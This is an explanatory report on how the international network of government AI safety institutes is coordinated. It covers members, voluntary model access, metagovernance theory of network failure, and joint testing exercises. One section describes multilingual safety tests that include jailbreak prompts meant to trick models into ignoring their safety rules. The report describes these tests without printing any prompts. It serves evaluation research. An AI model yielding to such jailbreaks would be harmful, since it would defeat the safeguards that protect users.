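# Who coordinates the international network of AI safety institutes

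## The institutes and their network

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models or studies how to test them. The UK and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments soon followed. Since November 2024, ten members have worked together in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"), originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The Network is not based on a treaty, and no member can give another orders.

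Several of the bodies have since dropped "safety" from their names or never had it. The British one is now the AI Security Institute, and the EU takes part through an office of the European Commission. "AI safety institutes" is still the most convenient name for the whole group.

### What an institute does

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treats the British, American and Japanese institutes as prototypes of an AI safety institute. All three were technical bodies inside government with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI. They left other AI questions to other agencies and had no regulatory powers. Their work centred on testing. Staff researched how to test models, wrote guidelines for industry, and connected governments, companies and scientists.

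In 2024 the British institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff. The American institute still gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

An institute without regulatory powers can see an unreleased model only if the developer agrees to show it. Testing by an outside body before release is called pre-deployment testing, and in the US it rests on voluntary agreements. The American body announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 (MeriTalk, *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's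 AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute also has no legal power to compel companies to share their models, and that only legislation could change this.

An institute that relies on developers' goodwill can lose access to models for reasons unrelated to either of them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the institute's scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models. This problem doesn't arise with open-weight models, which anyone can download and test without permission.

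### One evaluation, step by step

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. For example, an institute might test whether a new model could help an attacker find security holes in software.

The staff start by replacing a question that is too broad to test, such as whether a model is dangerous, with one they can test, such as whether it can find a known flaw in a short program without human help. They record the exact version of the model, because developers update models often. Then they choose a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a way to mark the answers. Here it might be a hundred small programs, each with one planted flaw.

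Next they write the prompt (the instructions the model receives with each task) and decide how long the model may work, which tools it may use, and how many tries it gets. A model that fails when given only a bare question may well succeed with a debugger and clearer instructions. Elicitation is the work of prompting and equipping a model so that a test shows what it can do. If the testers do it badly, the score will understate the model's ability.

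Two institutes can test the same model, calculate its score correctly, and still report different results, even when each program has one flaw and a computer can check the answer. (Open-ended tasks need a human judge or a second AI model, and both make mistakes.) If the model has a 20% chance of finding the flaw on any single try, and the tries are independent, an institute that allows one try per program will report a score of about 20%, while one that allows five tries and counts a program as solved if any of them succeeds will report 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

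Before they trust the score, the staff read the logs, which record what the model did step by step. A failure may come from a broken tool, or a success from an answer left in the test files. If so, they fix the set-up and run the test again. They then write a report that gives the question, the model version, the settings, the score and the limits of the result. They may keep some tasks secret. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the Canadian institute's argument for openness about methods, which made an exception for sensitive material such as weapons-related or cyber data sets. Such material could help people do harm or leak into the training data of later models.

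### From Seoul to San Francisco

Because a single test involves so many choices, institutes in different countries had an obvious reason to compare methods. Their governments first put this in writing at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). In it, leaders of ten countries and the EU expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network" that would speed up the science of AI safety. They said cooperation "may include", among other things, sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents and building evaluations together. The ten countries included Germany and Italy, which have no seats of their own in the Network, but not Kenya, which has one.

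Six months later the institutes themselves met in San Francisco. On 21 November 2024 they launched the Network with a one-page mission statement, which they issued as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). They described it as "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world" and chose four areas of work:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI;
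- common best practices for testing, possibly including joint testing exercises, in which several members test the same models and compare methods;
- shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results;
- inclusion of countries in all regions and at all levels of development.

The American institute was the network's first chair. In December 2025 the members adopted the network's present name and the UK became Network Coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The ten members have stayed the same, and they met again in Seoul in July 2026.

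### What the members promised

The network's two founding texts legally commit its members to very little. Neither contains the word "shall" or "must". In Seoul the leaders "intend" and "endeavour", and in San Francisco the institutes "plan", "aim" and "hope". The mission statement qualifies all four areas of work with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and the members undertake to pursue them "in line with our mandates". An institute can therefore test a model and withhold the results without breaking a promise.

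The two texts also don't set out a voting rule, how the members make decisions, or whether one member can block the rest. Nor do they create the post of chair. That post comes from a separate fact sheet on the launch, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, published in November 2024. The fact sheet lists governance, structure and the frequency of meetings as matters for the members to discuss once they had gathered.

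The Network has no budget either. Donors pledged more than $11 million at the launch, but they committed the money separately, and it was for research on the risks of synthetic content (images, sound and text that AI systems generate), not for running the Network. The US designated $3.8 million through its foreign aid agency. Australia pledged about $1.4 million a year and South Korea $1.8 million a year for four years, while three non-government funders promised a total of $4.25 million. These pledges add up to "more than $11 million" if one counts a single year of the Australian and Korean money.

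The two texts also have no procedure for settling disputes, such as when two institutes publish contradictory findings about the same model. They set no terms for admitting members or for leaving the network.

Such thin commitments made the Network easy to join, since a regulator, a research centre and a standards body could all sign without legal changes. They also leave everything the Network achieves dependent on its members' continued willingness. The Seoul Statement includes an intention to "define priorities" and "report progress", but the founders agreed to little else that would hold one another to account.

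### The ten members in late 2026

Both institutes that have led the Network went through upheaval in 2026. In July the British prime minister broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the AI Security Institute's parent department, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

The American institute had already become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence*. The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News reported in November that it has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials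 told the Associated Press that its staff now report informally to a White House office. The centre may gain a firmer legal basis, because a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill in June to establish it in statute, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports.

The evidence for other members is older. Araujo and colleagues described the Japanese and European bodies in October 2024 but found too little public information to analyse the Canadian and Singaporean ones. NIST's launch fact sheet does not describe a Kenyan body, and it mentions an Australian agency and a Korean programme only as research funders. In the table, a dash marks an unconfirmed entry, and the last column gives the date of the latest evidence.

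| Member | Body | Parent | Main task | Legal powers over developers | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | – (CSIRO, the national science agency, funds related research) | – | – | – | November 2024 |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Evaluations | – | Name: July 2026; task: 2024 |
| EU | European AI Office | European Commission | Regulation, codes of practice, evaluations | Yes, under the EU AI Act | October 2024 |
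| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | – | Evaluations | – | July 2026 |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Council for Science, Technology and Innovation | Evaluations, developing standards | None | October 2024 |
| Kenya | – | – | – | – | Membership only: July 2026 |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute programme | – | – (funds research on synthetic content) | – | November 2024 |
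| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute (the Digital Trust Centre) | – | Research, including on how to test AI systems | – | Name: July 2026; rest: 2024 |
| UK | AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office | Testing of frontier models, security research | None; developers share models voluntarily | November 2026 |
| US | CAISSI | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Testing for national-security risks, voluntary standards | None; agreements are voluntary | November 2026 |

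Unlike the British and American bodies, which have to ask companies to cooperate, the European AI Office can enforce law against those same companies.

### Three problems of coordination

Members this different, with no authority above them, run into trouble in three recurring ways.

Mandates overlap when two bodies are responsible for the same matter and no rule divides it between them. For example, the European AI Office regulates general-purpose models, many of them American, while CAISSI is meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Mandates can also overlap within a country. Araujo and colleagues note critics' complaints that the early institutes might duplicate the work of existing standards organisations.

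Institutes duplicate work when they test the same model separately. After the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026, the American centre assessed it and the British AI Security Institute measured its hacking abilities. Some repetition is useful because a second team can catch the first team's mistakes. But skilled testers are scarce, and when the Network launched, NIST said one of its purposes was to "minimize duplication of resources". It is hard to tell useful repetition from wasted effort when each institute chooses what to test.

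Test standards differ when bodies measure the same ability by different methods. The two institutes above, for example, scored one model at 20% and 67% because they had different rules on retries. In their first joint testing exercise, in 2024, the members found that small differences in method could affect the results. Differing standards also make the other two problems harder to solve. An institute can't safely skip its own test and rely on a foreign result unless it knows how the foreign testers got their number. If it repeats the test by a different method and gets a different score, the second result neither confirms nor refutes the first.

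## Metagovernance theory and the ways coordination fails

Coordination problems like these are much older than AI. Transport ministries, hospitals and environmental agencies also depend on bodies they can't command, and since the 1990s political scientists and sociologists have developed a theory of how such bodies work together and why they often fail to. Its central idea is metagovernance, which means arranging the conditions under which self-governing bodies coordinate. Much of the theory comes from Bob Jessop, a sociologist at Lancaster University in England who had been studying local economic partnerships.

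### Three modes of coordination

Jessop (2002), in *Governance and Metagovernance*, distinguishes three modes of coordination. In a hierarchy, someone with authority gives orders. In a market, actors buy and sell without a common plan. In a network, they negotiate. (Jessop also calls the network mode "heterarchy", or simply "governance".)

Suppose a company releases a powerful open-weight model and ten institutes want to know what it can do. In a hierarchy, a central authority would tell one institute to test the model's hacking abilities and another its knowledge of biology. In a market, governments would buy results from third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they neither develop nor use, and the evaluators with the best reputations would win the most business. In a network, the institutes would negotiate until they agreed on who should test what. The AI Network works almost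 entirely by negotiation, since its members neither take orders from one another nor charge one another for tests.

Each mode has its own measure of success and its own way of failing:

| Mode | Measure of success | Main failure | Secondary failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Efficient use of resources | Inefficiency | Market inadequacies |
| Hierarchy (typically a state) | Reaching the goals set from above | Ineffectiveness | Bureaucracy, red tape |
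| Network | Negotiated consent | "Noise", the "talking shop" | ?? |

The question marks are Jessop's own. For decades, scholars had studied how markets and states fail, but they had paid far less attention to how networks fail. He uses "noise" to mean that the partners don't understand one another. A talking shop is a network whose members meet, exchange views and issue statements without changing what they do.

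Failure is also harder to recognise in a network. A company can judge itself by its profits and a ministry by its targets, but the members of a network revise their goals as they negotiate. Jessop, in *The Rise of Governance and the Risks of Failure* (1998), suggests that a network fails when its members keep disagreeing about whether their goals are still valid and can't agree on new ones. He also allows a network to be judged by whether negotiation, over the long run, wastes less than a market would and achieves more than a hierarchy would. This second test is easier to apply to the AI Network, because its founding texts set no measurable targets. One can ask whether ten institutes that meet repeat less work, or produce results that are easier to compare, than ten that don't.

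Negotiation can achieve several things, some much harder than others. The easiest is what Jessop calls "noise reduction", in which partners learn what the others mean and why they care about it. Two institutes achieve it when each explains its rule on retries. In "negative coordination", each partner avoids harming the others, for example by warning another institute before publishing a result that contradicts its own. "Positive coordination" means pursuing a shared goal through joint action, such as a joint testing exercise. Free riding becomes a problem here because a member can enjoy the results without doing its share of the work.

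### The metagovernor's tools

When a mode of coordination works badly, a government can try to repair it by changing the rules of a market, reorganising a public body, or giving a network a better framework for its talks. The transfer of the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office was an organisational repair. A government can also change how much it relies on each mode, which Jessop calls "collibration". For example, if Parliament compelled developers to share unreleased models with the institute, Britain would rely more on command and less on negotiation, though the institute and the companies would still have to negotiate dates, technical access and secrecy.

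In Jessop's account, a metagovernor shapes the setting in which others make their own decisions, helps them learn from one another, and encourages a shared idea of what they are trying to do. He warns against confusing metagovernance with a level of government that rules over the others.

Sørensen and Torfing (2017), in *Metagoverning Collaborative Innovation in Governance Networks*, sort the available tools into four groups:

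- Framing gives the network its task, through objectives, funding, or a persuasive account of why the task matters.
- Design settles who takes part and by what rules.
- Facilitation makes cooperation easier. The metagovernor organises the process, mediates in conflicts and helps members learn from each other.
- Participation means that the metagovernor joins the work and influences it from inside.

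A metagovernor can frame and design from a distance, but has to be present to facilitate and participate. Sørensen and Torfing expect a combination of these to work best. They also warn that a metagovernor who controls too much takes away members' reason to take part, while one who does too little may let the network drift away from what the governments behind it want.

The metagovernor doesn't have to be a public authority. According to Sørensen and Torfing, it needs four resources, which they take from the political scientist Christopher Hood: authority, money, a central position with many contacts, and the organisational capacity to support the process. Authority can be a formal power to decide or the respect of the other members. A government or a separate secretariat coordinating the AI Network can have contacts, money and staff, but nobody has been given formal authority over the members,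 so a coordinator has to earn their respect.

### Five ways a network fails

No published work seems to apply metagovernance theory to the AI safety institutes. A relatively close case is S4D4C's *The procedural contribution of meta-governance*, which uses Jessop's three modes to analyse science diplomacy. The five failures listed below come from Jessop, but the signs for recognising them in the AI Network are new and untested.

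1. **An oversimplified picture.** Members have to simplify a complicated subject before they can act on it together. They fail if they leave out something important or misunderstand what causes what. A sign would be that the members agree on a common score for some ability, and then models with the same score behave very differently once users give them better tools. A related worry is that the subject may be unmanageable even for people who understand it well.

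2. **Trouble between persons, organisations or systems.** Cooperation between organisations often depends on trust between individuals, so it can collapse when one of them changes jobs. Organisations may also have different tasks. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, notes in *The AI Safety Institute Network* that it is largely up to each government to interpret how its institute should function. Finally, science, law and national security each follow their own logic: a scientist wants to publish, a regulator wants evidence that will stand up in court, and a security official may want to keep the same result secret. A sign would be that technical staff agree on a joint test and their agencies then can't agree on who may see the data.

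3. **A gap between delegates and those they represent.** The people in the room may reach an agreement that the people at home don't accept. Jessop expects this to damage the network's legitimacy and to make it harder to secure compliance. A sign would be that an institute's delegates endorse a common method while its own testers keep using the old one, or that a minister publicly rejects it.

4. **Partnerships on linked issues that nobody aligns.** Several networks may each work well and still get in one another's way. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* places the safety institutes alongside recommendations from the OECD and UNESCO, voluntary codes from the G7 and ASEAN, and EU legislation, and describes how so many efforts can seem incoherent or conflicting. A sign would be that two forums with some of the same members publish incompatible guidance on the same kind of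 test.

5. **Governments that rearrange the network for political advantage.** The state, in Jessop's words, "reserves to itself the right to open, close, juggle, and re-articulate" such arrangements. Networks often exist so that long-term work can continue undisturbed by elections, but the governments that allow this can change their minds. A sign would be that access, funding or membership changes after an election or a diplomatic quarrel, without a technical reason.

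One event can fit several entries. The White House's request in September 2026 that companies temporarily withhold new models from British testers looked like the fifth failure. If American officials were only worried about security, the episode belongs under the second, because a security agency and a testing institute wanted different things from the same model. The distinction affects the remedy, since better procedures for handling secrets might prevent a dispute about security but would do little to stop a government that wanted to use access as leverage.

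Jessop also discusses failures that come from capitalism, since his main subject was economic development. These failures matter less for a network of public testers, although the testers depend on companies that have commercial reasons to share or withhold their models.

### Four dilemmas

Some difficulties remain even when nobody makes a mistake. Jessop describes four dilemmas in which a network that avoids one danger moves closer to another.

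The members must choose between cooperation and competition. If each looks for short-term advantage, trust disappears. But if they value agreement too highly, they suppress conflicts they could learn from. For instance, two institutes with contradictory scores might settle on a vague joint statement instead of looking for the error. Members who wait for consensus also react slowly in an emergency.

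Openness conflicts with closure. A small, fixed group can make long-term commitments, but it may keep members who contribute little and shut out others who would contribute a lot. Members have less reason to invest in a group that anyone can enter or leave. *Foundations for the Future* (2021), a paper on institutions for AI governance, cites the EU's cooperation with "like-minded countries", which limits that cooperation to countries with a similar approach. The AI Network faced this choice at the start, when Germany and Italy were still potential members, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

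A network also needs governability, the capacity to steer in a common direction, and flexibility, the capacity to change. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) recommended, before the members first met, that they work towards consensus on some safety practices. Common practices make results comparable, but they can also tie all ten institutes to a method that stops working when the models change, so that they all miss the same thing. Jessop sees a similar trade-off in duplication, which costs money but preserves alternatives.

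The last dilemma is between accountability and efficiency. When many partners decide together, outsiders can't easily tell who was responsible for a decision or for the failure to make one. If a joint test overlooked a dangerous ability, each institute could blame the others. Clear lines of responsibility would solve this but could slow the work, since a test that needs approval from ten ministries may finish long after the model's release. Jessop adds that public-private partnerships can divert public resources to private ends. This could happen if a developer got free expert testing and then advertised the result.

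Jessop doesn't think a network can escape these dilemmas, but he suggests ways to live with them. Different bodies can specialise in opposite sides of a dilemma, or the network can treat the sides differently at different scales and over different periods. An open group with a long-term programme could exist beside a small, closed one that meets for a single task. This would suit AI testing quite well, because discussing methods needs many participants, while only a few need to handle a dangerous data set.

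### The wrong mode or too little capacity

In *Common But Differentiated Governance*, Meuleman and Niestroy (2015) consider which mode of governance to use for the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. They find that networks create trust and include many people but can lead to endless talk, and they ask who decides which parties may join and to whom those parties answer. Hierarchies are reliable, make responsibilities clear and can produce binding agreements, but they are inflexible and inward-looking. Markets are efficient and quick, but they lack trust and can't guarantee fair competition by themselves.

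Meuleman and Niestroy's Dutch example shows the same style producing different results. In 2001 the Netherlands adopted an environmental plan that relied more on cooperation and incentives than on legislation. Greenhouse growers, who had used a great deal of energy, became energy-neutral or produced a surplus. The plan also included a national switch to renewable energy, which had still not happened by 2015. Meuleman and Niestroy think the weak use of hierarchy was probably one of the reasons, and note that energy politics involves powerful vested interests. On that reading, negotiation works when all the participants can accept the outcome, which is less likely when a powerful one would lose.

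Howlett and Ramesh (2014), in *The two orders of governance failure*, offer a way to diagnose such cases. A first-order failure is a mismatch between the mode of governance and the problem. A second-order failure occurs when the mode is right but the government lacks the skills or resources to make it work. They recommend markets for problems of incentives, legal rules for uncertainty and risk, and networks for problems that people are willing to solve voluntarily. They expect a stronger government role to work better where one party's actions harm others or where everyone would prefer to let someone else do the work.

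By this test, the three coordination problems of the AI institutes are quite different from one another.

The network mode suits the problem of differing test standards. Most members gain if their results are comparable, much as drivers gain if everyone uses the same side of the road. Members may disagree about which method to adopt, but once they have adopted one, they have little reason to abandon it secretly. If they still fail to coordinate, the likely cause is second-order, such as too few staff or too little time to compare methods.

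Duplicated testing is harder to prevent. The institutes could save work by each testing different models, but each would then have to trust foreign results on matters of national security. Each would also be tempted to do less than its share. More staff would help with the workload but wouldn't remove either problem.

When mandates overlap, the mismatch may be first-order. A network can help two bodies understand who does what, but it can't settle a real conflict over whether European regulators or American officials should set the terms for an American company, because neither side has agreed to accept the outcome.

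Even where a network is the right choice, it takes time to build. Howlett and Ramesh point out that nobody can create trust and reciprocity by decree, and that they don't appear spontaneously as prices do in a market. They call the claim that networks combine the best of governments and markets "no more than an article of faith". Their own scheme should also be treated with some caution, since it is a conceptual model that they don't test on a set of cases. A failed network may suffer from both kinds of failure at once, which makes it hard to tell which came first.

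### Why metagovernance also fails

Jessop argues that no coordinator can always choose the right mix of governance modes. Metagovernance is itself a kind of governance, so it can fail for the same reasons as the modes it combines. There is no "Archimedean point" outside the system from which someone could see everything and guarantee success. The coordinator has incomplete information and its own interests, and it depends on political support. Meuleman and Niestroy agree that no metagovernor is completely neutral, since everyone has values and believes they are right. Sørensen and Torfing mention that there may also be competing metagovernors at different levels, whose efforts can contradict each other.

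One of the three parts of Jessop's practical answer is reflexivity, which means that participants decide what they would accept as a partial success and regularly check whether their actions are bringing them closer to it. They also ask why they have defined the problem as they have. For the AI Network, this could mean writing down, before a joint test, what result would show that the common method isn't good enough.

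Requisite variety is the principle that a coordinator needs as many kinds of response as there are kinds of disturbance. It comes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who gave it a mathematical form in 1956. If D kinds of disturbance can hit a system, the coordinator has R possible responses, and any single response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance, then even the best coordinator leaves at least D/R different outcomes. With six disturbances and two responses, at least three outcomes remain. To secure a single desired outcome every time, the coordinator needs six responses.

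The AI Network might face contradictory results, a member's loss of access to models, a new kind of model that makes old tests useless, or the departure of an important member. A coordinator that can only call a meeting has one response to all of these, so the outcomes vary as much as the disturbances do.

Jessop adapts Ashby's law to politics, where nobody can list all the disturbances in advance. He recommends keeping a broad repertoire of methods, including some that aren't currently needed, and being ready to switch between them. The spare methods become useful when the usual one fails, though they look wasteful until then. He returned to the idea in *Governance Failure, Metagovernance and its Failure* (2021), citing the sociologist Claus Offe's argument that a state survives in the long run only if it can change how it makes policy when its current approach stops working.

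The third part is irony, which means working as though the project could succeed while knowing that it will probably fail in some respect. Jessop contrasts the ironist with the cynic, who denies failures or presents them as successes. The ironist also chooses which kind of failure to risk and involves others in the choice. For example, members of the AI Network might openly decide that they would rather publish late than publish a score they can't reproduce.

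Jessop relies on the philosopher Jeff Malpas and the sociologist Gary Wickham, who argue that governance must always fail because nobody ever controls anything completely. If failure only means incomplete control, this is true but explains very little. Jessop's claim becomes useful when he distinguishes degrees and kinds of failure, because an observer can then find that one network failed badly in a particular way and another did not. An observer can use the signs in the list of five failures to make this judgment. If none of them appears over several years, that should count as evidence that the Network is working.

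### Without a state above the members

A bigger difficulty is that Jessop's networks operate inside a state. In his account, the state sets the ground rules, strengthens weaker parties, acts as a "court of appeal" in disputes and takes responsibility in the last resort. Negotiation therefore happens "in the shadow of hierarchy", a phrase he takes from the political scientist Fritz Scharpf. The partners have a reason to compromise because they know the government could step in. Howlett and Ramesh similarly assume that a government can give others more freedom but can always take it back.

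Each AI institute has a government of this kind at home, but no such government has authority over the ten members as a group. If the British and American institutes can't agree on a rule for retries, they don't have to worry that someone else will choose one for them, and they can keep using different rules.

A close parallel is Belgium, where the federal government and the regions have equal legal rank in their own areas. *How to Metagovern Collaborative Networks for the Promotion of Policy Innovations* (Stevens and Verhoest, 2016) examines a federal transport department that tried to coordinate a national plan for sustainable transport. The plan, begun in 1997, was meant to move more than 15% of road freight to railways and waterways by 2010. The department was both coordinator and participant, and it couldn't give orders to the regions.

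The department started by setting the procedure on its own. It sought agreement among the federal bodies first and planned to consult the regions afterwards, in five meetings. By the January 2000 deadline it had only a short document without concrete measures. It then gave the regions a larger role, but the talks missed a second deadline in 2001. In 2002 the department tried to speed up the talks by drafting a plan from the points on which there seemed to be general agreement. The regions considered this paternalistic, and in 2004 the parties agreed on four principles that limited what the department could do as coordinator. A year later the regions were concentrating on their own plans. The department ended the project in 2010, after 13 years, without an agreement.

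Stevens and Verhoest conclude that a coordinator with little authority should respect the limits of its mandate, build trust before it asks for results, and avoid treating its partners as subordinates. Their evidence is limited, because they studied one failure and no comparable success, and five of their seven interviewees worked for the department. They also report that the regions used the talks to demand more powers over railways, so a more tactful coordinator might have failed as well. The AI Network has an easier task in one respect, because its members don't have to agree on a single policy. But a coordinating institute that also takes part in the tests has the same double role as the Belgian department, and the other institutes may suspect it of favouring its own methods.

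Voluntary product standards are a more encouraging case. Meuleman and Niestroy cite Derkx and Glasbergen, who found that ambitious companies had used metagovernance to bring such standards together. The process produced strict reference standards rather than the lowest common denominator, and it built trust for later cooperation. So metagovernance doesn't always require a government in charge. But the participants chose to join because they already wanted high standards, and they operated in states with courts and laws.

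Political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal address the absence of a state most directly in their research on "orchestration". They study how international organisations achieve their goals when they can't command governments or companies. An orchestrator finds intermediaries that already share its goals, supports them with money, information or recognition, and works through them to influence a third group. The intermediaries take part voluntarily. For example, the UN Environment Programme helped build up the Global Reporting Initiative, which writes standards for companies' reports on their environmental and social effects. The UN body couldn't make companies report, but it could help an organisation that persuaded many of them to.

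*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites both Abbott's book on orchestration and an article by Abbott and Snidal on regulatory standards. If the Network used orchestration, its coordinator would support bodies such as third-party evaluators or standards organisations. It could give them test designs and public recognition, and they could spread a common method among developers. No member would have to obey another, and the coordinator could do more than call a meeting.

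Orchestration replaces only some of what the state does in Jessop's theory. It can set common rules and share information without command. It works best when suitable intermediaries exist and when others accept the orchestrator as the natural leader in its field, which a coordinator that is one of ten governments can't assume they will. It also doesn't provide a court of appeal. If a government tells the companies on its territory to stop sharing models with foreign testers, an orchestrator can't overrule it, and the other members can only try to persuade it or withhold whatever they can in return.

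## Three joint tests, 2024 to 2025

Between October 2024 and July 2025, members of the Network tested AI models together three times. They chose the models and benchmarks to improve their testing methods, not to show whether a model was safe. The exercises are still the best available evidence on whether institutes that meet and negotiate produce more comparable results than institutes that work alone.

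### One model, three teams

American, British and Singaporean teams ran the first exercise in October and November 2024, as a pilot for the San Francisco meeting. All three tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, and their experts met every week. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they used three public benchmarks:

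- GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems in words;
- SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text, so that a model loses points if it makes answers up;
- MMMLU, which tests a model in 14 languages.

The members admitted that the first two were probably "saturated", meaning that good models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. They used them anyway because they wanted to study the process of testing together. The teams recorded choices such as the temperature (which sets how random the model's output is) and the limit on answer length. They also ran tests on two software platforms, Inspect from the British institute and Moonshot from Singapore, to find out how well such tools could work together.

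| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score) | Prompt on SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 | Four worked examples, no written reasoning, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, no written reasoning, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, written reasoning, detailed instructions |

Singapore's first score on GSM8K was 6.5 points below the American one, although the three teams thought they were running the test the same way. Each gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason in writing before it answered, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight examples. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes for the gap.

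The first was output parsing, in which a program picks the final answer out of the model's text. If the model ends with "she has 18 dollars left" and the program is set up to read a bare number, it may mark a correct answer wrong. The second was the token limit, which caps how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may write. A model that reaches the limit halfway through a calculation never gets to its answer. Once the teams aligned these settings, Singapore's score for the same model rose to 96.2, with about one question in sixteen going from wrong to right.

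The British and American scores still differed by 1.6 points. The margins in the table match one standard error for a test of about 1,300 questions, the size of GSM8K's test set. If the margins are standard errors, the gap is about two of them, so chance could explain it but isn't very likely to. The British team apparently used different worked examples, which may account for some of the gap.

The gaps on SQuAD2.0 were larger and had a different cause. The teams followed the same broad strategy but deliberately wrote different prompts to see how much this would affect the results. The American team asked the model to reason in writing and spent extra time improving its instructions. The model scored 9.4 points higher in the American test than in the British one and 5.2 points higher than in Singapore's.

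SQuAD2.0's scoring method helps explain why instructions can matter so much. An F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, F1 = 2PR/(P + R). Precision (P) is the share of words in the model's answer that are in the correct answer, and recall (R) is the share of the correct answer's words that the model gives. If the correct answer is "France" and the model writes "northern France", P is 0.5, R is 1 and F1 is 0.67, although a human reader might well accept the answer. An instruction to copy the shortest possible phrase can therefore raise a model's score even if the model already understood the text.

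The pilot produced one gap in scores that came from faults and another, on SQuAD2.0, that came from choices. Everyone can agree to discard a score once they know that a parser misread the answers. But none of the three SQuAD2.0 scores was a mistake, so debugging would not have removed the differences between them.

### A rule that applies at 80 points

Suppose a government required extra safeguards for every model that scores 80 or more on SQuAD2.0. Llama 3.1 would need them based on the American test result, but not based on Singapore's or Britain's, which were 2.5 and 6.7 points below the threshold. No government has such a rule, and a reading test would be an odd basis for one.

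A longer test wouldn't resolve the difference between the British and American scores, because their margins of error, 0.4 and 0.3 points, are already far smaller than that difference. Averaging doesn't help either, because the mean of the three results is 77.8, which is below the limit even though one team has shown that the model can reach 82.7.

Which score should count depends on the rule's purpose. If the government is worried about what a determined user could get from the model, it should use the highest score that a competent team obtained without cheating. If it wants to know how the model performs for people who type a simple question, the score from the British prompt is probably more accurate. Either way, the rule needs to specify how testers should prompt the model, or whether it applies will depend on who does the testing. A developer would have reason to prefer the tester who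 makes the least effort, or the most effort if 80 were a minimum standard of quality.

During the pilot, the members tried reporting a range of scores across prompting strategies instead of a single number. For SQuAD2.0, the three scores run from 73.3 to 82.7, and an official seeing that range would at least know that the limit fell inside it. The Network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, returned to the choice between fixed and tuned prompts in its written guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

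### Ten languages

The American team ran the pilot's third benchmark, MMMLU, alone. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages with less training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team had given it worked examples only in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages. After discussing the results, the members concluded that native speakers could help make such tests fairer. The Network's staff includes native speakers of many languages, so this was an obvious next step.

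The second exercise, which members presented in Paris in February 2025, had one strand on languages and another on hacking. In the language strand, Singapore's institute tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The test started with 699 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). Members translated these or corrected machine translations, which gave more than 6,000 new prompts.

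A third AI model, the "judge", marked each answer as acceptable or not. People who knew the language then marked it again, and their verdict counted where the two disagreed. On this measure, the two models gave acceptable answers 85.1% and 73.7% of the time on average. (Vij and colleagues call them Model A and Model B and don't reveal which is which.) Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, within about 10 to 15%. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest, while protection of intellectual property was the strongest in most languages. On privacy, both models unexpectedly did worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8% and 14%.

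The judge disagreed with the human markers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages:

| Language | Judge and humans disagreed (%) |
|---|---|
| Korean | 6.7 |
| French | 8.3 |
| Farsi | 8.9 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6 |
| Telugu | 15.0 |
| Japanese | 18.9 |

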